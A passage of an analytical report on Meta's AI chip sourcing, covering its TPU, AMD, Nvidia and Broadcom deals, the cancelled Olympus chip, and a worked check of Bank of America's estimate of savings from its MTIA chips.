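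The size of the Google deal is the least certain. Reuters' *Meta to Spend Billions to Rent Google AI Chips* (2026) relays a report by the technology publication The Information that Meta would rent Google's TPUs for several years. Meta and Google declined to comment. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026) says Meta planned to train and run its next language models on them. On 22 October, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* confirmed that TPUs were serving AI models in production at Meta. They run SGLang, a program similar to vLLM, in a new version that works directly with PyTorch.

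Some of Meta's chip suppliers are also helping to pay for its expansion. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia is investing $3 billion and AMD $1 billion in a Meta share sale of up to $95 billion. Broadcom is apparently investing another $1 billion, so the investments don't reveal much about which chips Meta prefers.

### A deliberate mix, or insurance

When it announced the AMD agreement, Meta (2026) described a "portfolio-based approach" that combines hardware from several partners with MTIA. In July, AMD said that using different kinds of chip lets Meta match each one to the work it does best. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* predicts that custom chips will take over predictable, high-volume inference at the large technology companies while GPUs continue to train frontier models.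 This division of work would explain why MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly inference chips.

The cancellation of Olympus is good evidence that Meta also wanted protection against problems with its own chips. Bloomingbit's *Meta signs AI chip deal with Google after Nvidia and AMD*, again relying on The Information, reports that executives feared Olympus would be hard to mass-produce and thought its software less stable than Nvidia's. They worried that depending on it could leave Meta behind OpenAI and Google. Chen's *Meta reportedly scraps advanced in-house AI chip* also connects the cancellation with greater reliance on outside suppliers. Meta also scrapped one version of Iris, and it had already fallen back on GPUs once, in 2022.

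Meta is buying outside chips for some of the same work MTIA does, so matching chips to different jobs doesn't fully explain its purchases. Mark Zuckerberg described the AMD agreement as a way "to deploy efficient inference compute", which is also the purpose of MTIA 450 and 500. The custom AMD GPU is reportedly for recommendation systems, MTIA's original job. Google's TPUs are also doing inference at Meta. Other purchases, including the Nvidia GPUs for training large models, are for work that MTIA doesn't do.

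Meta's need for capacity explains much of this overlap, though it also looks like insurance. Even if Broadcom delivered all 3 gigawatts by the end of 2027, a year ahead of its forecast, Meta would need about 11 more from elsewhere to reach 14. It would therefore have to buy outside chips for inference even with complete confidence in MTIA.

The idea that Meta is buying other companies' chips as insurance against problems with its own is most convincing for training, where Meta cancelled a chip and then needed a substitute. The purchases are too large to be mainly a response to doubts about MTIA 450 and 500. They would still make a failure of those chips less damaging, because Meta could replace a missing gigawatt of MTIA by taking more of AMD's 6 gigawatts.

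### How much money the chips could save

Meta's best published evidence of savings is still the average saving of 44 per cent for MTIA 200, or about 1.8 times the performance per dollar. The gains per watt were less consistent, and Meta claimed only a "competitive" cost for MTIA 300.

For the later chips, Meta argues more generally that mainstream chips are built for large-scale training, which makes them less cost-effective at inference, according to Tom's Hardware. This is plausible, given how little arithmetic text generation needs. But Meta has published speeds and power limits for MTIA 400, 450 and 500 without prices, so outsiders can't check their performance per dollar. Duprey's article also reports a claim by Hock Tan of Broadcom, which sells custom chips, that such chips outperform GPUs at half the cost.

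Bank of America estimated in September that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using MTIA instead of buying chips from others. Duprey lists the main assumptions:

- Meta adds 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity that it owns, at a total cost of about $200 billion.
- Chips make up 60 per cent of this cost.
- Meta's chips cost about 40 per cent less than equivalent ones from other companies.
- MTIA 450 arrives in the first half of 2027 and MTIA 500 later that year.

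Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions together gives the $8.5 billion, but it doesn't:

$$\$200\ \text{billion} \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = \$48\ \text{billion}.$$

That would be the saving if all of the new chips were MTIAs. The bank must have assumed a much smaller share, and dividing 8.5 by 48 gives about 18 per cent. That share of 5 to 6 gigawatts is close to 1 gigawatt of MTIA. This matches Broadcom's first commitment, perhaps not by coincidence, although Duprey's article doesn't give the bank's figure.

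The estimate therefore depends on Meta putting about a gigawatt of MTIA chips into use during 2027. This seems optimistic given Broadcom's delivery dates, although MTIA 400 and 450 chips from other orders could cover some of the shortfall. The table shows roughly how the saving changes with the amount installed and the price advantage, using the bank's chip cost of about $22 billion per gigawatt (60 per cent of $200 billion, divided by 5.5).

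| MTIA installed in 2027 | 40% cheaper | 20% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $8.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 0.5 GW | $4.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 0.25 GW | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

The price advantage is also uncertain. A 40 per cent discount is close to the saving on MTIA 200, but that chip used cheap memory and ran models that suited it. MTIA 450 and 500 need large amounts of HBM, which is expensive for every buyer.

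The discount also depends on which outside chip Meta would otherwise buy. In the bank's model, MTIA would cost about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to the $11 billion to $12 billion that the analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated for Broadcom's custom accelerators in general. But AMD's agreement is worth up to $60 billion for up to 6 gigawatts, or about $10 billion per gigawatt, before counting the value of the AMD shares. If these figures are comparable, MTIA has no advantage over AMD in purchase price and would have to do about 30 per cent more work per gigawatt to match AMD's chips in work per dollar. They may not be, because the deals could include different amounts of networking and other equipment. Still, the large saving is probably relative to Nvidia's chips.

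Even a saving of $8.5 billion would be only about 4 per cent of the $200 billion in the bank's model, and the estimate doesn't appear to subtract what Meta spends on designing the chips. The saving would also reach Meta's profits slowly, because companies spread the cost of servers over the years they expect to use them. Over five years, for example, it would add about $1.7 billion a year.

If a chip is late, Meta could permanently lose part of this saving. Zuckerberg told investors in July that others were offering to buy computing from Meta at "a significant premium over what we paid for it", according to Meta's transcript. Leaving a finished data centre empty for several months until MTIA 450 arrives would therefore be expensive. Meta would more likely fill the space with GPUs, and would then have little reason to replace them with MTIA chips for several years.
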